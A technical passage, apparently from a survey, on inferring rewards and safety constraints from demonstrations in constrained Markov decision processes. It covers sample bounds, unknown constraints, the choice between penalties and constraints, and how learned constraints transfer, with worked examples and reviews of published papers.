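The last column gives the theorem's second guarantee, for entropy regularisation with β = 1. The guarantee bounds the distance between the two policies by √(2ε/β). This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in each state, which is at most 2, averaged over the states the expert visits. Adding features slightly increases the number of trajectories needed, because d appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling d to 72 adds about 2,200 trajectories.

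The first part of the proof bounds the error in each feature's average. Stopping at step T changes this average by at most γᵀR, which the choice of T keeps below ε/8. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded numbers can be from its expected value, keeps the sampling error below ε/4 for all features at once. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the min-max objective is off by at most 3ε/8 for every reward in the class. This is within the ε/2 that the second part of the proof requires. The second part applies the ε/2 bound twice, once for the policy that solves the problem and once for the value of the problem, so the loss is at most ε.

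The constants are looser than necessary, since 3ε/8 is less than ε/2. Using the full ε/2 would reduce the requirement in the example from about 23,300 to about 10,300 trajectories. The theorem as printed doesn't assume regularisation, although its bound on the loss needs it. Without regularisation, a constant reward can solve the estimated problem, and a policy that is optimal for a constant reward may perform very badly under the true one.

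The theorem bounds the loss of the inferred policy in the same setting and under the same limits, but it does not bound the error in the inferred reward. Suppose the observer sees 10,000 choices by the agent with the 75% cap, whose true reward difference is 2, and allows differences of up to 5. The observed share of risky choices will typically differ from 75% by a few tenths of a percentage point. If it is 74.6%, the min-max problem has a unique solution of 1.08. If it is 75.4%, no permitted policy takes the risky action that often, so the objective keeps falling as the difference grows, and the solution is 5, the largest value allowed.

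These two kinds of error are about equally likely, and more data doesn't remove them, because the estimate still falls on one side of the cap or the other. Under the cap, the two rewards lead to policies of 74.6% and 75%, which lose at most 0.004. Without the cap, the policies they lead to lose about 0.07 and 0.10.

### Faster rates and why an active limit blocks them

According to Theorem 5.1, reducing the error by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper improves this to 10 times as many for entropy-regularised experts without safety limits. This result applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of features.

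The improvement comes from the curvature of the min-max objective, which is bowl-shaped near the best weights. A small error in the estimated feature averages shifts the minimum in proportion to the error, and the extra loss grows with the square of that shift. With n demonstrations, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so the extra loss shrinks like 1/n.

The paper proves the same rate for the squared error in the weights, where errors count more in directions that affect behaviour more strongly. If the transitions are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The rate also holds when no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, with the error measured relative to the best reward in the class. However, it applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises as the loss gets flatter in its flattest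 direction.

An active safety limit can make the loss flat in one direction. In the one-state example, if the reward difference Δ is at least 1.10, the capped agent's best objective is 0.75Δ + 0.562. This is linear in Δ, so the curvature at the true value, Δ = 2, is zero. The proof of the fast rate requires positive curvature in every direction, so the rate does not carry over to a class that can express the cost of an active limit.

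The 2026 paper also compares the min-max problem with maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward whose optimal policy makes the observed actions most probable. The two agree when data are unlimited or transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the min-max problem is still convex, but the maximum-likelihood problem generally is not, so an algorithm solving it may get stuck at a poor solution.

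### Judging whether a limit is active

The observer can estimate the expert's cost under limit i by computing Σ Ψᵢ(s,a) μ̂(s,a). If the cost of a single step is always between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding step in the proof of Theorem 5.1 also gives a margin of error for this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error is at most

√( log(2/δ) / (2N) ).

At δ = 0.05 this is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 1.4 points for 10,000. The recordings also omit the cost of steps after T, which is at most γ^(T+1), or about 1.1 points for T = 42 and γ = 0.9. To check k limits at once, the observer replaces 2/δ with 2k/δ.

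Suppose the cap on time in B is 30% and the observer estimates that the agent spends 27% of its time there. With 1,000 runs, the true share could be as high as 32.4%, so the cap may be active. With 10,000 runs, the true share is at most 29.5%, so the observer can conclude that the cap is slack.

Data can show that a limit is slack but can't prove that it is active, because an expert who stops just short of the threshold looks the same as one who reaches it. By this bound, distinguishing a share of 74.5% from 75% takes about 74,000 independent choices. If the whole range of plausible costs lies above the threshold, either the expert breaks the limit or the observer has the wrong cost, threshold or discount factor. Changing the threshold slightly is more informative, because the cost usually changes with it if the limit is active.

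Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events. With 10,000 runs, its margin is 1.4 points, which is large for a threshold of 2%. A number between 0 and 1 that averages 0.02 has a variance of at most 0.0196, so the usual normal approximation gives a margin of at most 0.27 points for the same number of runs.

If an observer mistakes an active limit for a slack one, more data makes them more confident in a wrong estimate. With 10,000 choices by the capped agent, the baseline formula gives a reward difference of 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05. With a million choices, the interval shrinks to ±0.005. The true difference of 2 lies far outside both intervals.

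Mistaking a slack cap for an active one makes the set needlessly wide. Suppose the true difference is 1.05, so the agent would take the risky action 74% of the time with or without the cap. An observer who believes the cap is active concludes only that the difference is at least 1.05, although the data determine it almost exactly. The set still contains the true difference, but if the observer allows differences of up to 5 and follows Lazzati and Metelli's robust rule, the chosen policy takes the risky action about 93% of the time once the cap is gone and loses about 0.12.

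Treating an inactive limit as active is usually less harmful than the reverse, because the true reward stays in the set of candidates and further observations can still narrow that set. It is therefore sensible to treat a limit as active unless the data rule this out.

### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested constrained and unconstrained inference in the gridworld from the previous section, which limits the expert's time in two restricted areas. The expert is entropy-regularised with β = 1. As before, one reward class has features for the 20 boundary cells and the other has features for all 36 cells.

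The first part of the experiment used the expert's exact occupancy measure, and the previous section gave the resulting losses of reward. The table below shows the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. Half of this sum is the share of time the agent would have to spend differently to match the expert.

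| Features | Inference accounts for the limits | Error with the limits | Error after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boundary cells | Yes | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| All 36 cells | Yes | 0.000002 | 0.021 |
| 20 boundary cells | No | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| All 36 cells | No | 0.009 | 0.28 |

With unconstrained inference, the larger class imitated the expert fairly well while the limits applied, because it can express penalties for the restricted areas. The smaller class uses only the boundary cells and can't express these penalties, so it did less well even while the limits applied.

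In theory, the error of 0.009 should be zero. The safety costs depend only on the cell, so the larger class contains the penalised reward r − Ψξ*, which reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly under the conditions of Proposition 3.4. The error probably comes from numerical optimisation.

The second part used sampled demonstrations and a feature for every cell. It compared bounding the sum of the weights' absolute values with bounding the square root of their summed squares. Both kinds of inference used 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories, with ten independent sets of demonstrations for each number. Every trajectory was 10,000 steps long, which practically eliminates truncation error, but ordinary discount factors make nearly all of those steps negligible.

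With constrained inference, the error in the policy fell towards zero as the number of trajectories grew, as Theorem 5.1 predicts. With unconstrained inference, the error stayed large. The authors attribute this large error to the reward class, and the numbers support that explanation. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells, so its absolute weights add up to 1, the most that the first bound allows. The square root of the sum of its squared weights is 0.71, which equals the second bound. Neither class can therefore include a reward that adds penalties for the restricted areas to the true reward.

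The error in the recovered reward depended mainly on the bound. With either kind of inference, the recovered rewards were much closer to the true one when the bound applied to absolute values. Such a bound favours rewards that are zero in most cells, and the true reward was zero in 34 of 36. This bound would help less if the true reward were spread over many cells.

The experiment confirms that the algorithm behaves as the theory predicts when the theory's assumptions hold. The transition law, safety costs and thresholds were known, and the expert was exactly optimal for the assumed model. The bounds on the weights also matched the size of the true reward, which an observer wouldn't normally know. There was only one true reward and one pair of restricted areas, and the ten repetitions varied only the demonstrations. The results therefore show that ignoring limits can make results much worse,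 but not how often or by how much in other problems. The experiment tested no change other than removing the limits, so it provides no evidence about transfer to new dynamics.

### Experts who are not optimal

The 2023 paper assumes an optimal expert and leaves approximately optimal ones to future work. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) scores each reward by its compatibility with the demonstrations instead of classifying it as consistent or inconsistent. The score depends on how far the expert falls short of the best possible total under that reward, with a smaller shortfall meaning greater compatibility. If the observer knows that the expert's shortfall is between L and U, the consistent rewards are those that put it in this range. If L is above zero, constant rewards are excluded, because every policy has a shortfall of zero under them.

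Lazzati and colleagues show that estimating the whole set of consistent rewards becomes impractical when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, instead checks whether a given reward is compatible. For these linear problems, the number of samples it needs to learn the transition law depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The guarantees have the same form for optimal and suboptimal experts, but they don't cover safety constraints.

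The definition extends to a CMDP if the best possible total is taken over permitted policies only. The min-max problem minimises this shortfall. Allowing a small tolerance then avoids the jump between 1.08 and 5 in the one-state example. Suppose the observer accepts every reward with a shortfall of at most 0.01. If the observed share is 74.6%, the reward difference can be anything from 0.76 to 3.59. If the share is 75.4%, the difference has no upper limit. The accepted range includes the true difference of 2 in both cases.

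Kim and colleagues study several suboptimal demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer declares an upper bound on the shortfall and keeps the rewards consistent with it. The inferred set is the overlap of these sets, so adding a demonstrator can shrink it but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared bound is smaller than the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs they did visit. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 40 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, the set is certain to shrink if the bound is below 0.005.

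Combining data from several demonstrators can recover the right rewards even if none of them is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

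They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks that required calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one of the tools. The trained model scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

The linear constraints in this method are conditions on the reward, not safety limits on the agent, but the method can be extended to a CMDP. With v and ξ chosen as in the second test of a given reward, the observer requires

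(1 − γ) Σ ν₀(s) v(s) + Σᵢ ξᵢ bᵢ − r·μᵏ ≤ εᵏ

for each demonstrator k, where μᵏ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and εᵏ the declared bound.

In this setting, an imperfect demonstrator's behaviour can give an upper bound on how much more the risky action is worth than the safe one, which a perfect maximiser's behaviour would not. Suppose an agent without regularisation faces the 75% cap but takes the risky action only 70% of the time, and the observer knows that its expected reward is at most 0.1 below the maximum the cap allows. If the risky action is worth Δ more than the safe one, the agent gives up 0.05Δ by not using its full allowance, so Δ is at most 2.

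This conclusion depends on the declared shortfall. If the true shortfall were 0.2, Δ could be as large as 4, and the observer might wrongly exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may not be available in practice, and suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking how well the resulting policy performs.

### Revealed preferences and agents that are still learning

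Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, builds constraints into the problem from the start. Part of the monograph uses revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what consumers value from their purchases at different prices. The constraint is the consumer's budget, and it is always active because consumers are assumed to prefer more of any good and therefore spend the whole budget.

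Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition for a finite list of purchases to be consistent with maximising some utility. Let αₖ be the prices at observation k, scaled so that the budget is 1, and βₖ the quantities bought. There must be numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 such that

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) for every pair of observations k and s.

Here φₖ is the utility of the purchase and λₖ is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget. Suppose apples cost 0.5 and pears 0.25, and a consumer buys two apples. The prices are then swapped, and the consumer buys two pears. Each time, the other purchase would have cost half as much, so the consumer appears to prefer apples to pears and pears to apples. No utility that increases with every good can explain both choices.

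Measurement error can produce the same pattern, so Krishnamurthy adds a statistical test. It finds the smallest relaxation of Afriat's inequalities that makes the data consistent and compares it with what noise alone could produce. In the fruit example, the relaxation is 0.5. If each recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, noise would almost never produce a discrepancy this large, and the test rejects utility maximisation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, noise does so about 20% of the time, and the test does not reject utility maximisation at the 5% level. The observer chooses the maximum rate of false rejections in advance but must know the noise distribution.

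This test handles constraints and noise together, but it applies to separate choices under changing budgets, not to a policy in an environment with states and transitions. For a CMDP, Krishnamurthy uses a different method, in which an observer watches the agent while it is still learning. In the example, the agent maximises its average reward per step under a limit on an average cost, as in a network with a fairness requirement. The observer sees the policy parameters the agent tries and a noisy estimate of the gradient at each, and does not need to know the transition law.

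The method runs a random walk through the space of policy parameters. At each step, the walk moves along the gradient the agent has just computed, plus random noise. The gradient gets more weight if the agent computed it near the walk's current position. In the long run, the walk visits each position in proportion to the exponential of a multiple of the agent's expected reward there. The logarithm of the visit frequencies therefore gives the expected reward as a function of the policy, up to scale and an additive constant.

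Gradients can contain information that a finished policy lacks. In the one-state example, the expected reward rises by 2 for each unit increase in the probability of the risky action, and this slope is the same at every probability, including 75%. An observer who sees the gradient of the reward without the penalty can learn the true reward difference, even though the agent never exceeds the cap. But a learning agent may follow the gradient of the penalised reward instead. At the optimal multiplier of 0.90, that slope is 1.10, and the observer again can't separate the reward from the penalty.

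## Inferring rewards when the constraints are unknown

Observers often don't know all the rules an agent follows. Drivers may keep a distance from other cars that isn't specified in any traffic code, and a trading desk may have internal limits that outsiders never see. Without knowing the safety costs and thresholds, an observer can't compute the feasible set F, so Theorem 4.5 no longer gives a definite set of rewards.

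### Every reward fits some constraint

Suppose an entropy-regularised agent uses every action in every state, and an observer knows its policy π, the transition law, the discount factor and β but considers any safety cost possible. The agent's behaviour then rules out no reward. The argument below derives this from the theory for known constraints; it is not a published theorem.

Let r be any reward. The baseline formula gives one reward that explains the policy without any constraint, g(s,a) = β log π(a|s). Take the difference between the two as the safety cost, and set the threshold to the cost that the observed policy incurs:

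Ψ(s,a) = r(s,a) − β log π(a|s) and b = Σ Ψ(s,a) μ(s,a).

Any occupancy measure μ′ that satisfies this limit then has

r·μ′ − f(μ′) = [g·μ′ − f(μ′)] + Ψ·μ′ ≤ [g·μ − f(μ)] + b = r·μ − f(μ).

The inequality holds because μ is optimal for g without constraints and because Ψ·μ′ is at most b. The observed policy is therefore optimal for r under this one constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier of 1.

Some of these costs may be negative. Many papers require costs between 0 and 1, but that requirement doesn't help the observer, because adding a constant to Ψ and b and then dividing both by a positive number leaves the constraint unchanged and can bring the costs into any range.

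In the one-state example, the agent takes the risky action 75% of the time and β = 1. For rewards of 0 and 2, the formula gives costs of 1.39 for the safe action and 2.29 for the risky one. Subtracting 1.39 and dividing by 0.90 rescales these to 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.75, which is the original cap. If the agent instead strongly dislikes the risky action, with rewards of 0 and −5, the costs are 1.39 and −4.71. These rescale to 1 and 0, with a threshold of 0.25. This constraint limits the safe action to 25%, which forces the agent to take the risky one 75% of the time.

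| Reward difference | Share of risky actions without a rule | Rule that leads to 75% | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | Risky at least 75% | 6.10 |
| 0 | 50% | Risky at least 75% | 1.10 |
| 1.10 | 75% | None needed | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | Risky at most 75% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99% | Risky at most 75% | 3.90 |

An observer who knew that the rule was a cap could conclude that the difference was at least 1.10. If the rule might also be a quota, this lower bound no longer follows.

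The same construction works for a pure maximiser, where g is zero. The cost then equals the reward, so the rule forbids the agent from earning more reward than it already does. Nobody would write such a safety rule, but an observer who allows any cost cannot exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann reached a related conclusion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into policies, and they let the planner be irrational. Any reward then fits any policy, given a suitable planner. For example, an agent that minimises its reward behaves the same as one that maximises the opposite reward. The derivation above requires the agent to maximise perfectly subject to one linear limit, which allows far less freedom, yet every reward still fits.

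Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. When the constraints are unknown, the simplest explanation can even be a wrong one. In the original example, the simplest explanation of the 75% is a reward difference of 1.10 and no rule, which is false. They concluded that the observer needs assumptions that can't be derived from behaviour. For a constrained agent, these can be about the reward, the type of cost, or which agents share the same limits.

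### Inferring the constraint from a known reward

Most work on unknown constraints is in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the constraint and usually takes the reward as given. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains that this assumption is made because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. The assumption suits tasks with an obvious goal, such as reaching a destination quickly, where only the rules are unknown.

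*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents an early method for inferring hard bans in environments without random transitions. In its model, the expert takes each permitted trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and never takes a forbidden one. The observer looks for the bans that make the demonstrations most probable. These bans must permit every demonstrated trajectory, so a ban can make the demonstrations more probable only by removing other trajectories, and its effect is largest when the expert would otherwise have taken those trajectories often.

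Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with total rewards of 10, 9 and 2, and ten demonstrations all follow the second route. Without a ban, the expert would choose that route 27% of the time, so the probability of all ten following it would be about 2 in a million. Banning a state on the first route raises that probability to 99%. Banning the third route too would raise it to 100%, but the method deducts a fixed amount for each ban, which may outweigh this small gain. The algorithm adds forbidden states greedily, one at a time.

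Malik and colleagues extended the idea to continuous states and actions in 2021. Forbidden states can't be listed one by one there, so a neural network estimates the probability that an action is allowed in a given state. An additional term in the training objective favours constraints that forbid little.

Preferring few bans is a convention, because the demonstrations don't show whether the third route is open. A robot that relies on the inferred rules might later have a reason to take that route. Subramanian and colleagues proposed a more cautious method in 2024. According to the survey, the user chooses a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one. The user can also use the method to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

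For limits on averages, Theorem 4.5 shows how much a known reward contributes. If an entropy-regularised expert uses every action, rearranging the theorem gives

Σᵢ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s,a) = r(s,a) − β log π(a|s) − η(s) + γ E[η(s′)].

The observer knows r and π, and so can determine the total penalty up to potential shaping. In the one-state example, an observer who knows that the rewards are 0 and 2 finds a penalty of 0.90 on the risky action and can conclude that the rule is a cap, not a quota.

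However, this total doesn't show how many rules there are. In an earlier example, one limit capped risky action A at 40%, another capped A and B together at 80%, and the agent took each of them 40% of the time. Suppose the safe action, A and B have known rewards of 0, 3 and 2. The behaviour then implies a total penalty of 2.31 on A and 1.31 on B. A single rule with these penalties as its costs and a threshold of 1.45 explains the behaviour perfectly. But in a new task where A is worth 0 and B is worth 5, an agent following that single rule would take risky actions 99% of the time, although the true rules allow at most 80%.

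### Using several tasks that share a constraint

Demonstrations of different tasks can prevent such mistakes. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They assume that the observer knows the reward for each task, has a class of candidate constraints that includes the true one, and knows that the same constraint applies to every task.

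The method is a game between a learner for each task and an opponent who chooses the constraint. The learners maximise their rewards under the current constraint. The opponent then picks the constraint that the learners violate most compared with the experts, so it forbids high-reward behaviour that the experts avoided. With only one task, the opponent tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Data from other tasks limit this, because whatever any expert did must remain allowed.

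According to their Lemma 3.2, the constraint can be recovered exactly from nm different optimal experts in a problem with n states and m actions, if each expert could earn more reward without the constraint. The experts would then determine the cost up to its scale. This is too strong. All occupancy measures under one transition law satisfy the same flow equations, so adding potential shaping to the cost and adjusting the threshold to match never changes which policies comply. At best, the experts determine the cost up to scale and shaping. This requires n(m − 1) experts with sufficiently different behaviour, or 30 in a problem with 10 states and 4 actions.

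By contrast, one entropy-regularised expert under a single limit would be enough, because its action frequencies reveal the size of the penalty, as the formula for the total penalty shows. Observers who don't trust the entropy model need more tasks.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, the learned policies are on average nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts'. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

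They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze without passing through its walls. The learner saw demonstrations of ten tasks with different start and goal positions, but not the walls. On a map of 100 cells, the constraint learned from all ten tasks matched the true walls everywhere. The constraint learned from one task wrongly marked 15 open cells as walls, which would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them didn't work either.

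### Safe demonstrations with unknown rewards

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the observer knows the rewards. It uses demonstrations from agents that may have different rewards but share the same constraints, like drivers who take different routes under the same traffic rules. The demonstrations must be safe but need not be optimal.

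The method works because if two policies satisfy a limit on an expected cost, so does every weighted average of their occupancy measures. The set of all weighted averages of the demonstrated occupancy measures is called their convex hull, and every policy in it is therefore safe. In large problems, a shorter list of known features can replace the occupancy measure if the costs are weighted sums of those features. To plan for a new reward, the observer writes the faces of the hull as linear limits and solves an ordinary CMDP.

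Suppose three agents in the one-state problem take the risky action 40%, 60% and 75% of the time. Any share between 40% and 75% is safe. A share of 80% might be unsafe, and so might 30%, since the constraints could require a minimum share. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull, here the range from 40% to 75%, is guaranteed to be safe, because the true limits could be exactly those of the hull.

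The hull can also be used to infer the rewards, which isn't done in their paper. Suppose several optimal experts act under the same transition law, starting distribution and unknown limits. Every policy in the hull is permitted, so each expert's policy must score at least as well on that expert's reward as any other policy in the hull. Conversely, every reward that meets this condition is possible, because the hull may be the true feasible set. The observer can therefore apply Theorem 4.5 with the hull in place of F. With a single expert, the hull is one point, so every reward meets the condition, as derived at the start of the section.

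For the three agents, with β = 1, this gives:

| Share of risky actions | Inferred reward difference |
|---|---|
| 40% | At most −0.41 |
| 60% | Exactly 0.41 |
| 75% | At least 1.10 |

The agent at 60% could have moved in either direction without breaking a limit, since others safely did. Its choice therefore reflects its reward alone, and the baseline formula applies. Limits may have stopped the agents at 40% and 75% from going further, so the observer can only bound each one's reward. With more states and actions, an agent's reward is known up to potential shaping only if other agents surround it in every direction. The most extreme agents never meet this condition, although their rewards may be the ones a regulator most wants to know.

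A small hull makes the observer too cautious. Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that an agent confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer this objection for cases where the rewards are linear in the features, the demonstrations are optimal, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. With enough demonstrations, the hull will almost certainly contain the best safe policy for the new task. If the true safe set has 10 corners, their bound gives a 95% probability of this after about 1,060 demonstrations.

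Lindner and colleagues tested their method on grids of 100 cells, with limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of them. The method returned safe policies in the original grid, with new goals, and after random movements were removed. In a driving simulator with a four-way intersection, its policies also stayed safe when defensive drivers were replaced by aggressive ones, and they earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

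### Inferring the reward and the constraint together

Some methods try to infer the reward and the constraints together. If the expert is entropy-regularised and uses every action, the observer can compute only the reward minus the total penalty, up to shaping. Separating the reward from the penalty requires assumptions about the form of each. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the penalty is a weighted sum of other known features, the observer can apply the rank condition of Proposition 4.14 with a list of possible costs in place of the known ones. If the condition holds, only one reward fits, and the penalty is also unique if its features are independent of each other and of shaping.

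In an earlier example, three actions brought profits of 0, 2 and 1, and the agent took them 25%, 50% and 25% of the time under a cap on the two risky actions together. Suppose the observer doesn't know about the cap but assumes that the reward is w times the profit and that any rule treats the two risky actions alike. With β = 1, the frequencies give

2w − ξ = 0.69 and w − ξ = 0.

So w and ξ are both 0.69. The observer recovers the correct reward and can tell that the constraint is a cap, because a quota would have made ξ negative. If one of the risky actions might have a separate rule, there are three unknowns and only two equations, so the inference fails.

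The survey describes three published approaches. In one, Park and colleagues (2019) divide each trajectory into segments and give each segment its own goal and forbidden states. The reward within a segment depends only on reaching the goal, so the constraint accounts for more of the behaviour.

Liu and Zhu (2022) infer one reward and one constraint for the whole task. For each candidate reward, their algorithm finds a matching cost, then adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. They assume that the reward and the cost are linear in known features, which makes the matching cost unique and guarantees that the algorithm converges, though not necessarily to the true reward. If the same feature appears in both the reward and the cost, the data still don't determine which of them it belongs to.

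Jang and colleagues (2023) infer an overall reward while splitting it into a task reward and a constraint. The user chooses features that describe the task. The task reward explains as much of the overall reward as those features allow, and the remainder becomes the constraint. This works well if the features leave out everything the rules restrict. In the one-state example, a feature for the risky action would account for the whole difference of 1.10, leaving nothing to indicate a cap.

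### Learning a penalty instead of a constraint

Even when the reward is known, inferring a constraint is awkward because the observer has to find a cost, a multiplier and a policy that depend on one another. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) merges the cost and the multiplier into a single penalty on the known reward. Ordinary reward-inference methods can then learn this penalty. The project page, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, describes the original and simplified problems as equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions. In simulated continuous-control tasks, the simpler method performed as well as or better than earlier ones and was easier to implement and tune.

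That result fits the theory for an unchanged setting, where the right penalty reproduces the constrained agent's behaviour. The dispute is about what happens when the setting changes. In the survey's example, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 but passes through a forbidden state, and the next shortest earns 9. The expert takes the longer path, which a penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state would explain, since it reduces the shorter path to 8.5. If the longer path later earns only 8, an agent with the penalty switches to the shorter path, while an agent banned from the forbidden state still takes the longer one.

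A penalty of 100 would have kept the agent away in both settings. But the demonstrations only require a penalty above 1, so the observer has no reason to choose 100. A large enough change in the rewards can also offset any fixed penalty.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inferring a constraint with inferring a penalty, both in theory and in experiments. Their upper bound on the number of samples is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for a constraint as for a penalty, or 100 times at γ = 0.9. To infer a constraint, the observer also has to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since the constraint must have prevented those. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that constraints need more data, but the penalty method did converge faster in the paper's gridworlds.

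The paper's theorem on safety gives the condition under which a learned penalty fails. In the original setting, the expert's action is worth more than the forbidden one by some margin. If new rewards or dynamics raise the forbidden action's value, relative to the alternatives, by more than this margin, the agent will take it. In a worked example with γ = 0.7, the goal is worth 10 and the penalty on a forbidden cell is 3. At the decisive step, the forbidden route is worth 1.9 and the safe one 2.4. In a new setting with a goal worth 20 and some random movement, the forbidden route is worth 6.8 and the safe one 4.0. Even without the random movement, the agent would switch to the forbidden route once the goal was worth more than about 12.

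Yue and colleagues then tested transfer in four gridworlds. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to values between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Agents with the learned penalties entered forbidden cells in the new settings, while agents with the learned constraints avoided those cells and earned as much as the expert. In a simulated running robot, a 10% increase in reward and some sensor noise made the learned penalty unsafe. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

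With a positive threshold, the learned cost has a smaller advantage. In one gridworld, the penalty remained safe for goal rewards of up to 1.4 and failed at 1.6 and above, while the learned cost was safe at every value up to 2. But a change in the dynamics can make the learned cost unsafe too. Suppose that entering a cell has a true cost of 1, the threshold is 0.8 and the expert stays away. Ignoring discounting, a learned cost of 0.85 is equally consistent with this behaviour. If the move into the cell starts to fail 10% of the time, the learned expected cost of trying it falls to 0.765, below the threshold, so the agent tries it, although the true expected cost is 0.9.

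Even for hard bans, the safety guarantee covers only actions that would have increased the agent's reward in both the old setting and the new one. The demonstrations give no evidence of a forbidden cell that is far from every old route, but the direct route to a new goal may pass through that cell.

A shared penalty also fails across tasks. Under the 75% cap, agents with reward differences of 2 and 5 need penalties of 0.90 and 3.90, so no single penalty reproduces the behaviour of both. Lindner and colleagues prove a similar result, and in their gridworlds the shared penalties led to unsafe policies even when the method was given the true rewards. Kim, Swamy and colleagues avoid the problem by learning one cost and giving each task its own multiplier. An observer who expects the task to change should therefore infer a cost and a threshold rather than a penalty.

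### Learned constraints that depend on the dynamics

Learned constraints may transfer less well than this comparison suggests. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri et al., 2025) found that constraint inference tends to recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, called a backward reachable tube, which is larger than the set of failures themselves.

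Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop from its usual speed, and the only rule is that it must not hit a barrier. A careful driver is never within 30 metres of the barrier at that speed. The demonstrations contain no collisions and no states that make one inevitable, so an observer can't tell from them that only collisions are forbidden. The observer may instead learn a rule against being within 30 metres of the barrier at that speed.

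This rule is convenient for the same car, because an agent that obeys it doesn't have to work out in advance whether it can still stop. But the 30 metres comes from that car's brakes, not from the original rule. A car that can stop within 15 metres would brake earlier than it has to. For a car that needs 50 metres, the learned region is too small, and an agent that only checks whether its next step is allowed would brake too late.
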